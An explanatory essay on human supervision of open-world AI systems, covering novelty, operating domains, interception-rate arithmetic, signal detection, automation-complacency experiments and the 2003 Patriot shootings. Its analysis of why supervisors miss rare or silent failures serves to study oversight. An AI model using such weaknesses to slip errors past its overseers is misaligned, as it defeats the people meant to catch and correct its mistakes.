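# Human supervision as a safeguard for open-world AI systems

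## What is an open-world AI system, and why is a person asked to watch it?

An open-world AI system works in a setting where situations can arise that its designers did not foresee and its training data did not cover. Examples include driverless taxis in city traffic and AI agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little instruction on each step. Nobody can list every situation such a system will encounter or every way it will fail, so the usual remedy is to have a person watch it and step in when necessary. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and developers design AI agents to stop and ask for the user's approval (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Researchers have argued since the early 1980s about how much safety the person adds.

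### Open and closed worlds

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by sudden, unannounced changes that make a system perform worse, because someone is using it in conditions that the designers did not anticipate or the training data left out. Such a change, called a novelty, breaks an assumption on which the system rests. In chess, for example, an opponent may try a new opening, the rooks and bishops may swap starting squares, or captured pieces may return to the game after a delay. These examples come from a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. The programme kept the people who invented the novelties apart from the people who built the AI systems, so that the builders could not prepare for them.

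In a closed world, by contrast, the possible answers have a natural limit. A door camera that recognises the staff of one building works from a fixed list, while a system that must name any face has no such list. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that sorts pictures into n categories. An object of kind n + 1 can always appear, and the classifier must then fail because every available answer is wrong, though the wrong label may look just like a right one. A "none of the above" category helps only if the classification method gives it special support, and even then it is hard to know how far to trust the answer "unknown".

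The gap can be very wide. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) recalls a classifier from around 2010 that sorted photographs of small freshwater animals, mostly insects, into 54 kinds with about 90% accuracy. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and the nets also bring up leaves and trash. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first solving the problem of kinds missing from its training data.

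Whether a change counts as a novelty depends on what the system was relying on. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, give an example for present-day AI agents: an agent saves its work to a certain folder, on the unstated assumption that the folder accepts new files, and someone has made the folder read-only. The task is the same and still possible, but the old way of doing it no longer works. An agent that saved its work elsewhere would never notice. (All seven language models in their tests succeeded less often after changes of this sort.)

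Dietterich distinguishes what a system can represent, what its designers know about and what could possibly happen. The insect classifier could represent little beyond its own task. Large modern models, trained on very broad data, can represent nearly everything their designers know about, so fewer things are new to them. The range of what could happen is still larger than both, and presumably has no limit.

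### Why testing cannot list every situation

A finite data set cannot cover every combination of conditions in the physical world. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, consider describing a system's surroundings by n features, which splits them into 2ⁿ cells to sample and test. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining or whether a truck is present, already give more than a billion cells, and that counts only the features somebody thought of. They point to a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that took four ordinary conditions together: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Carmakers collect driving scenarios from real and simulated vehicles to try to complete the list, but the work is expensive and no one knows how to tell when the list is long enough.

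AI agents make the listing even harder. Developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions, so, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, nobody can list all the sequences of actions they might take, and testing many-step behaviour takes far more resources than testing single answers.

Engineers therefore design and approve the system for a limited set of conditions, called its operating domain. The car industry's term is "operational design domain", and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists weather, geography, time of day and the presence of certain road features among the possible limits. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples: a feature that drives only in slow freeway traffic, in fair weather and on well-kept roads, and a vehicle that stays inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle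 has to detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then either hand control back to a human driver or bring itself to a condition of minimum risk.

An operating domain reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Inside the domain, designers list the hazards they know, put a safety margin around each and optimise everything else. Dietterich calls the result "robust yet fragile" because the system is well protected against the hazards on the list but exposed to the rest. Hard cases can look ordinary, as recent problems at the robotaxi company Waymo show. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell,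 2026) reports that, in the same month, several cars caused traffic jams on streets flooded by a storm. Designers can foresee that cars will encounter floods and police officers, but it is much harder to foresee a particular flood on a particular street or a particular officer's gesture.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose approval or decision the system needs before its output takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop or override it. The word "supervisor" covers both. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. They differ in what happens when the person does nothing, since a system with a gate waits and one with a switch carries on.

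Their example is a car. If it changes lanes only after the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route around traffic but the driver may overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. When it brakes in an emergency, the driver has neither role, because the braking is over before anyone could correct it. The same person can therefore hold several roles within a minute, so saying that a system "has a human in the loop" is not very informative unless we know which decisions are meant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems (2026)* raises the same problem with AI agents, where a user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that follow.

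Asking a person to confirm a system's choices can cause delays, as it did in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. In some unusual situations, however, a car sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how a remote team advises the car without taking control of it. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up, and according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the slow replies added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

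Pressure of this kind pushes organisations from having a person approve actions in advance (a human in the loop) towards having a person monitor the system and stop it if needed (a human on the loop). In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems (2026)*, nearly everyone agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human".

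Three terms from research on automation describe what can go well or badly for a supervisor in either position. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or assuming all is well because it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary.

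### The case for the human fallback

People bring a lot of knowledge to unfamiliar situations that they were never taught for the job. A driver who has never met a flooded street still knows that water hides its depth, and can usually work out what an officer wants from an unfamiliar gesture. People also improvise. Holder and colleagues write that when tasks change quickly or assumptions break, AI systems can fail where people adapt robustly. They cite a 2024 comparison on physics puzzles in the style of Angry Birds, in which people still handled novelties better than the AI systems did. Those systems are now outdated, so the comparison is little guide to the size of the gap today. Dietterich observed that in 2024 only people, including drivers, safety monitors, update teams and regulators, noticed and compensated when something unexpected disturbed a safety-critical system, such as a new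 kind of object on the road or a cut in staff. That observation concerns whole organisations and may hold for longer.

Supervision can also make harm rarer. If a machine makes a harmful error once in a thousand trips and a supervisor catches nine in ten of those errors, harm falls to once in ten thousand trips. No one has to predict the errors, because the supervisor only has to recognise them when they happen, and a person who judges separately from the machine has a fair chance of seeing what it missed. Hardly any other safeguard has this advantage, which is attractive for a system whose possible failures cannot all be listed.

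Human supervision also has a precedent in traditional safety engineering, which, Rueß and Burton write, ultimately rests on a fallback to a responsible human operator, together with predictable machine behaviour and a well-defined setting. On this view, having a person watch an AI system continues a practice that engineers already trust. *Reframing AI Loss of Control (2026)* still recommends such supervision for every safety-critical use of AI, provided the person has knowledge of the field, training and support. It also concedes that the safeguard stops being useful once the person treats the machine's suggestions as unquestionable.

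Rueß and Burton do not think the tradition carries over. An automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any human could, so no human can serve as a fallback, and they expect this to be true of more and more systems as autonomy grows. Kroll and Berzins think the difficulties of human supervision are manageable. But they also say that supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective, partly because skills deteriorate without practice, an argument with a long history.

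### Bainbridge's objection

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts from a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. These include taking over when conditions turn abnormal. The problem is greater in an open-world system, because a novelty is by definition something the designer made no provision for.

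Automation also deprives operators of practice. An experienced plant operator can change the output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a beginner again. When this out-of-practice operator is called to take over, something is probably already wrong, and handling it takes more skill than usual.

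Knowledge suffers in a similar way, because people retrieve well what they use often and understand little of what they have learned only in a classroom. Operators also need a picture of the plant's present state, which takes time to build. Those who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to act quickly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

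A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, yet then expects a person to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is also a weak basis for accepting or rejecting them.

Training can't fully prepare operators, because "unknown faults cannot be simulated". Instructors can teach general strategies and give practice with rare events they know about, but they can't teach properties of the system that nobody has discovered. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies drill operators in following procedures and then rely on their intelligence when the procedures don't cover a situation. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may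 need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge gave reasons to expect supervisors to fail but did not measure how often they do. She also suggested remedies, including a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. In a 2017 tribute with the same main title as Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch reviewed decades of later research and accidents and judged the problems unresolved. Mitchell and colleagues now apply the argument to AI agents, where they expect long use to wear down the abilities people need to oversee them.

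Bainbridge also accepted the other side's main premise, writing that people who work without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". So the disagreement is less about whether people can help in a situation no one planned for than about whether they can still help after hours or years of watching, with seconds or minutes to act. The obvious way to support supervisors is to tell them what the system can and cannot do, and show them what it is doing now. That leaves open whether a well-informed person can make up for a system whose failures nobody can predict.

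## What must a supervisor do for an intervention to prevent harm?

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out in time. The intervention fails if any of these steps fails. A driver who mistakes floodwater for a wet road will not brake, and one who recognises the flood but brakes too late will still drive into it.

Several fields divide the supervisor's task into much the same sequence of steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (INERIS, 2009), a method for hazardous industrial sites in France, divides a human safety task into obtaining information, diagnosing the situation and acting. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability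 into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reduces the sequence to "detect – think – do" and notes that companies that count an operator as a safeguard often consider only detection.

Each step of an intervention has its own requirements. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist checks an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The radiologist needs the relevant information in time, and must pick out the cue that matters and interpret it correctly. To act on it, the radiologist then needs the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the tool, and a way to do so that is practical in the circumstances.

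Supervisors can misunderstand a system even when they are watching it closely. Kroll and Berzins cite the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009 and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017, in which they say trained and experienced crews misinterpreted signals from their own systems. Supervisors can also understand a system too late. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, imagine an AI that advises an air traffic controller where to fit an unexpected arrival into the landing queue. If the controller takes too long to make sense of the advice, it is no longer useful. After a few such experiences, the controller may start to ignore the system or follow it without understanding it.

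For these reasons Kroll and Berzins think it matters little whether a human is "involved", since some human always is. They ask four questions instead:

- Can people override individual decisions?
- Does the design of the system take operators' concerns into account?
- Can people stop an unintended effect before it becomes real?
- Will they notice that the system has degraded or failed, and can they put it right?

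An e-mail service does well on these questions although nobody approves each message. Its operators see how much harmful mail the filters block, can change the settings, and can remove a fraudulent message from inboxes after delivery. At the other extreme, a person approves decisions that a computer has in effect already made. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls this "a veneer of human oversight". A supervisor who monitors a system and can step in (a human on the loop) can therefore have more real power than one who must approve each decision (a human in the loop).

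### The interception rate

The interception rate is the share of a system's harmful errors that the supervisor stops before they do harm. It is a product of probabilities:

interception rate = P(notice) × P(understand, given noticing) × P(stop in time, given noticing and understanding)

The last term covers both choosing a response and carrying it out. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method for deciding whether to approve an AI system, uses nearly the same product, with the steps "detect", "intervene in time" and "contain". Each probability is conditional on the previous steps succeeding, so the probabilities can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another. If the supervisor never acts in time, the product is zero even when detection is good.

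If the system makes harmful errors at a rate *e*, the harm that remains is

remaining harm = *e* × (1 − interception rate)

Here *e* counts errors that will do harm unless someone stops them. The formula also assumes that a stopped error does no harm and that the supervisor causes none. The second assumption is optimistic, because overseers sometimes introduce errors of their own, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If *e* instead counts every failure, including harmless ones, a supervisor who catches mostly harmless failures leaves more harm than the formula predicts, as Srivastava notes.

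In an invented example, a system makes one harmful error in 10,000 actions. The supervisor notices 60% of these errors, understands 80% of those and stops 70% of those in time. The developers then make the system ten times more reliable, and the supervisor, who now encounters errors much less often, notices only 15% of them.

| | Original system | Ten times more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors per 100,000 actions | 10 | 1 |
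| Noticed | 60% | 15% |
| Understood, if noticed | 80% | 80% |
| Stopped in time, if understood | 70% | 70% |
| Interception rate | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| Harm per 100,000 actions | 6.6 | 0.9 |

The supervisor is now a much weaker safeguard, but the system as a whole is about seven times safer. The improvement came from the machine, so someone who looks only at total harm might wrongly credit the supervisor, while someone who looks only at the interception rate would conclude that safety had declined.

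The result depends on how good the supervisor was to begin with. This one stopped only a third of the errors, so losing that supervision could add little harm. With nobody watching, the improved system would do harm once in 100,000 actions. But if a supervisor intercepts 90% of errors and better reliability lowers this to 20%, the share that gets through rises from 10% to 80%. The system must then make one eighth as many errors to keep harm at the same level. A modest gain in reliability can therefore increase harm if it makes a very good supervisor much less effective.

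Because the success rates of the steps multiply, improving only one step also has a limited effect. Even if the supervisor of the original system noticed every error, failures at the later steps would keep the interception rate at 56%. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time together stop only about 66% of errors.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A supervisor who stopped every action would notice every error, so the noticing rate alone is an incomplete measure. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying judgements made on uncertain evidence, addresses this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for human oversight of both inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that use the theory to measure how well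 people check information an AI has extracted.

Suppose each of the system's actions looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor, who reacts when the suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful errors look more suspicious on average, but some look routine, and some correct actions look odd. Reacting to a harmful error is a hit, and reacting to a harmless action is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more of both.

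Sensitivity is the ability to tell errors from harmless actions, wherever the threshold lies. In the simplest version of the theory, where the two sets of impressions form bell curves of equal width, it is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance along the bell curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that the supervisor can't tell errors from harmless actions. Two supervisors with the same sensitivity can have very different noticing rates because one is more cautious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this to tests of how well people check AI work. If a test scores only the errors people catch, they can do well by marking everything as wrong, so the test should also include true but surprising statements and count how often people wrongly change them.

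When harmful errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. In the original system, one action in 10,000 is a harmful error, and the supervisor notices 60% of these errors. Suppose the supervisor also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. In a million actions, the supervisor will then notice 60 of the 100 harmful errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 168 will be correct. A supervisor who stops the system at each alarm will be wrong nearly every time, and the people who depend on the system will soon complain.

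Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms, but the supervisor then notices fewer harmful actions. If the same supervisor, with the same sensitivity, cuts false alarms to one in a thousand harmless actions, about one alarm in 34 is correct, but the share of harmful actions noticed drops from 60% to 30%. To keep noticing 60% and be right half the time, the supervisor would need a false-alarm rate of about six in 100,000, which requires a *d′* of 4.1, compared with 2.6 in this example.

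The best threshold for stopping an action depends on how rare harmful errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose missing a harmful error is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, and there are 9,999 harmless actions for every harmful one. Stopping is then worthwhile only when the evidence is at least about ten times as likely to appear with a harmful action as with a harmless one. If the system becomes ten times more reliable, that ratio rises to about a hundred. Adjusting the threshold to match means the supervisor in this example notices about 31% of harmful errors instead of 65%. This drop doesn't come from inattention, so telling people to concentrate won't reverse it. Clearer evidence would help because it raises sensitivity, and less disruptive stops would help because they justify a lower threshold.

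### What the average hides

So far the example has assumed that all errors are equally easy to notice. Suppose instead that two thirds of a system's errors are familiar ones, of which the supervisor notices 80%, and one third are novel ones, of which the supervisor notices 20%. The supervisor still notices 60% of errors overall. If the system moves to a setting where 90% of errors are novel, that figure falls to 26%, although the supervisor is no worse at noticing either kind. The interception rate falls from 33.6% to about 15% if the supervisor understands novel errors as readily as familiar ones, and would probably be lower because that is unlikely.

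Improving the system can also change the mix of errors. Engineers can most easily fix the errors they know about, which are often the ones a supervisor would also recognise. If they fix all the familiar errors in this example, total harm falls, but the supervisor misses 80% of the errors that remain. A noticing rate measured before the fix would be three times the actual rate after it.

A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are between people who look very alike. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could catch such errors by giving 801 untrained reviewers 12 pairs of photographs each. Nine pairs showed different people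 whom one of four commercial algorithms would have matched at some threshold, and three showed the same person twice.

The reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that appear only at looser settings and 21% of those that survive at much stricter settings, and their sensitivity fell from 1.81 to 1.24. They also rejected, or were unsure about, a third of the genuine matches, which in a supervisor would count as false alarms. Stricter settings may still be safer overall because they let through far fewer false matches, but a figure for human review measured at a loose setting would overstate what reviewers add at a strict one. At the strictest settings, the rate at which reviewers accepted false matches also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of comparable accuracy. An interception rate measured for one person working with one system may therefore not apply to another.

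These pairs were deliberately difficult, and reviewers knew that any pair might show two different people. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well people do when errors are rare, but it shows that the cases a better machine still gets wrong can be harder for people too.

### Why the supervisor is not an independent layer

Engineers in the process industries treat safeguards as layers of protection. If two independent layers each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), analysts usually assume that an operator responds correctly to an alarm 90% of the time, if the alarm is clear and reliable and the action is simple and well documented. A layer that fails at least half the time does not count as independent protection, so the supervisor in the worked example, who stops only a third of errors, would not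 qualify.

The same reasoning underlies the earlier example, in which a supervisor cuts harm from one in 1,000 trips to one in 10,000 by catching nine errors in ten. The result is correct if somebody measured that rate on the machine's own errors. If the rate comes from testing the person separately, harm could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000 trips. At the upper end, the person fails in every case where the machine does and so prevents no harm. Srivastava recommends using the full range of possibilities unless there is evidence that the failures are independent.

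People who favour pairing humans with AI rely on the same arithmetic. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss 6%. If the AI spotted only hazards that the researcher also spotted, they would miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone. The paper therefore limits its claim to cases where human and AI errors are weakly correlated.

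There are several reasons to expect a stronger correlation between a supervisor's failures and an AI system's, one of which is that both often rely on the same information. Chambers explains that Britain's safety regulator does not let a company count an operator as a separate layer of protection if the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time. Supervisors of AI systems are often in that position, because they see the road through the vehicle's cameras or learn what an AI agent did from the agent's own summary. If the camera fails to show an obstacle or the summary doesn't mention that a file was deleted, the supervisor is likely to miss it too. Such silent failures are especially likely with a novelty, because a system that doesn't recognise the change is unlikely to raise an alarm.

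Cases that are hard for both the reviewer and the system can have the same effect, even when the two share no equipment. The face reviewers never saw the algorithms' decisions, yet they did worse on the pairs that the algorithms rated most alike. In practice, a reviewer usually knows the machine's decision, and this influences their judgement. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses a signal detection model to show that this influence is partly rational. A person with a useful warning system should react more readily when it gives a warning and less readily when it is silent. This policy gives the best results on average, but it makes the person less likely to catch the errors that the system fails to flag.

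One event may also trigger many errors at once, leaving a supervisor who could handle any one of them without enough time to handle them all. Requests from Waymo's cars piled up in much the same way during the San Francisco power cut. Average harm may look acceptable even when the worst day is no better than it would be without a supervisor.

Industrial safety authorities limit how much they rely on a person as a safeguard. According to INERIS, French official guidance normally rates the operator who runs a process no higher than the first level of a confidence scale, and allows the second level for a separate person who repeats the check. Before the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, according to Chambers, British fuel depots relied on operators both to run tank filling and to reduce its risks. After the explosion, the depots added a final electromechanical layer of protection.

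For AI systems, Srivastava proposes giving human oversight no credit until someone has measured it by planting errors in the supervisor's work at a realistic workload. This would replace an assumed 90% with a measured figure and capture much of the dependence between person and machine. But testers can plant only errors they have thought of, so the test measures how well the supervisor catches foreseen failures. For an open-world system, the result is better read as an upper estimate of the share of unforeseen failures the supervisor will catch.

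## How well do people watch a machine that is nearly always right?

In most experiments, people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. In one experiment that approximated a near-perfect system, only about a third of participants noticed the one target the system missed. Psychologists have measured this kind of monitoring since the Second World War. They largely agree that people miss rare failures, but they disagree about whether those people are doing anything wrong.

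### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock face with a single hand that moved one small step each second and occasionally jumped two. Volunteers watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key at each double jump. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. Mackworth published the result in 1948, and Buckley and colleagues (2016) trace research on lapses of attention back to it.

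One theory is that monotony lets the mind drift. Another is that continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited capacity for effort. Grier and colleagues (2003) defend the second theory against the old assumption that watching is dull but undemanding. They also note that in a typical laboratory task only 2% to 5% of events are signals, and that the share in real jobs may be lower.

Part of the decrement may come from people becoming more reluctant to report signals, rather than less able to detect them. Parasuraman showed in 1979 that the ability to tell signals from non-signals, called sensitivity in signal detection theory, falls mainly when events come quickly and each must be compared with something held in memory. In other tasks, sensitivity stays much the same, and people mostly raise their threshold for reporting a signal.

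People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and need more evidence before they report a target.

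Later work qualified this result but did not overturn it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Some of the misses had been slips by people who had got used to answering "no" and pressed the key too soon. But the effect also appears among professionals whose answers are not hasty key presses. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of breast images when they read them as part of a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and 12% when the same images were read in a session where half the cases were cancers.

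### When a machine does the first check

The people in these studies searched for the signals themselves. A supervisor usually watches a machine that does the searching, while also doing other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on that arrangement, with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four half-hour sessions, each participant steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those.

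For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught seven in eight malfunctions for one group and nine in sixteen for another. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were noticing far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. On average, they caught 33% of failures when reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or not.

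So the participants could detect the failures, but they missed them when they had other things to do and had seen no recent reason to doubt the machine.

The experiment is weaker evidence about machines that are nearly always right. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, or about one every five minutes, which no airline would accept. The experiment also compared steady routines with unsteady ones, so it does not isolate the effect of high reliability. A follow-up by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, also in 1993, varied the level of reliability. People caught more failures when the routine was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who watched the gauges with no automation.

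Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots and again found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. This extends the evidence beyond the earlier group of 40, but this study also tested novices in a simulation.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures much rarer, with the automation failing just once in a 30-minute session. People who divided their attention between monitoring the engine, steering and managing fuel did worse than when they handled the engine gauges manually. They also showed a vigilance decrement, as fewer of them noticed a failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. People who only had to watch the engine display did equally well early and late.

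In Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand over three sessions while monitoring several displays for failures. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system and was worse on displays that took more thought to read. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on what appear to be the same two studies, also found that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it monitored less well overall. This correlation doesn't show that trust caused the poorer monitoring.

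The experiment closest to this question is *Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of participants noticed the overlooked target, while 67% noticed the false alarm. Unlike a false alarm, a silent failure gives people nothing on the screen to check, so everything looks normal.

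People who noticed the mistakes trusted the system less afterwards, but people who missed them came to trust it more. A supervisor who misses a failure thinks the machine has succeeded again, so their trust can keep rising while the machine fails, and their own record of its reliability will be too favourable.

### Silence and wrong advice

Researchers call it an error of omission when a supervisor does nothing because the automation gave no warning, and an error of commission when the supervisor follows its wrong advice. Errors of commission are harder to explain by inattention alone, since the person has to act.

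*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which eighty students did simulated flight tasks that included watching gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid on the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

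Students without the aid read the gauges almost perfectly, so difficulty reading the gauges can't explain the results of students with the aid. The aid changed what students did with information that was in front of them the whole time.

Adding a second person, as cockpits do, doesn't provide an independent safeguard if both people wait for the same aid to alert them. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same researchers and Rosenblatt, compared students working alone with students in pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. A later study of professional pilots also found no benefit from a second crew member.

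Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people focus on those they must do by hand and neglect the one that seems to run without them. A heavier workload increases this competition. Each uneventful check also makes the next seem less necessary, much as repeated harmless requests can lead the user of an AI agent to approve by habit. The review also concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency and that experts show both effects.

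Their account explains why people in the 1993 experiments did well when they had only the gauges to watch. Errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, need further explanation. Some people never look at the other evidence. Others look at it without taking it in, or notice the conflict and decide that the machine must be right. Only the first of these causes would show up clearly in a record of where people looked.

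Ordinary learning could be enough to make people complacent about automation, even without a careless attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model built from simple units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the improvement when the operator gets manual control back from time to time. Fitting these known findings doesn't prove that people work the same way.

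### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose software classifies objects in the sky and can run most of an engagement automatically.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the aircraft's descent met them. The Patriot crew's display showed a missile coming straight at them.

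The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The system sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They fired, and the inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

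The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance across the war and found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

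A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong often when it fires. By the board's estimate, Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the software's error rate per observation was tiny. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The system was therefore wrong in 18% of those engagements. A crew that judged it by its overall record would have trusted it far too much when deciding whether to fire. Neither official summary counts the false tracks that crews recognised and left alone, so the shootings can't be used to work out how often crews caught the software's errors.

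Hawley blames automation bias but traces it to decisions that others made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but training did not cover the warnings. Drills rewarded routine, and the organisation's culture stressed reacting quickly and "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that operators had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had faded. A US military investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

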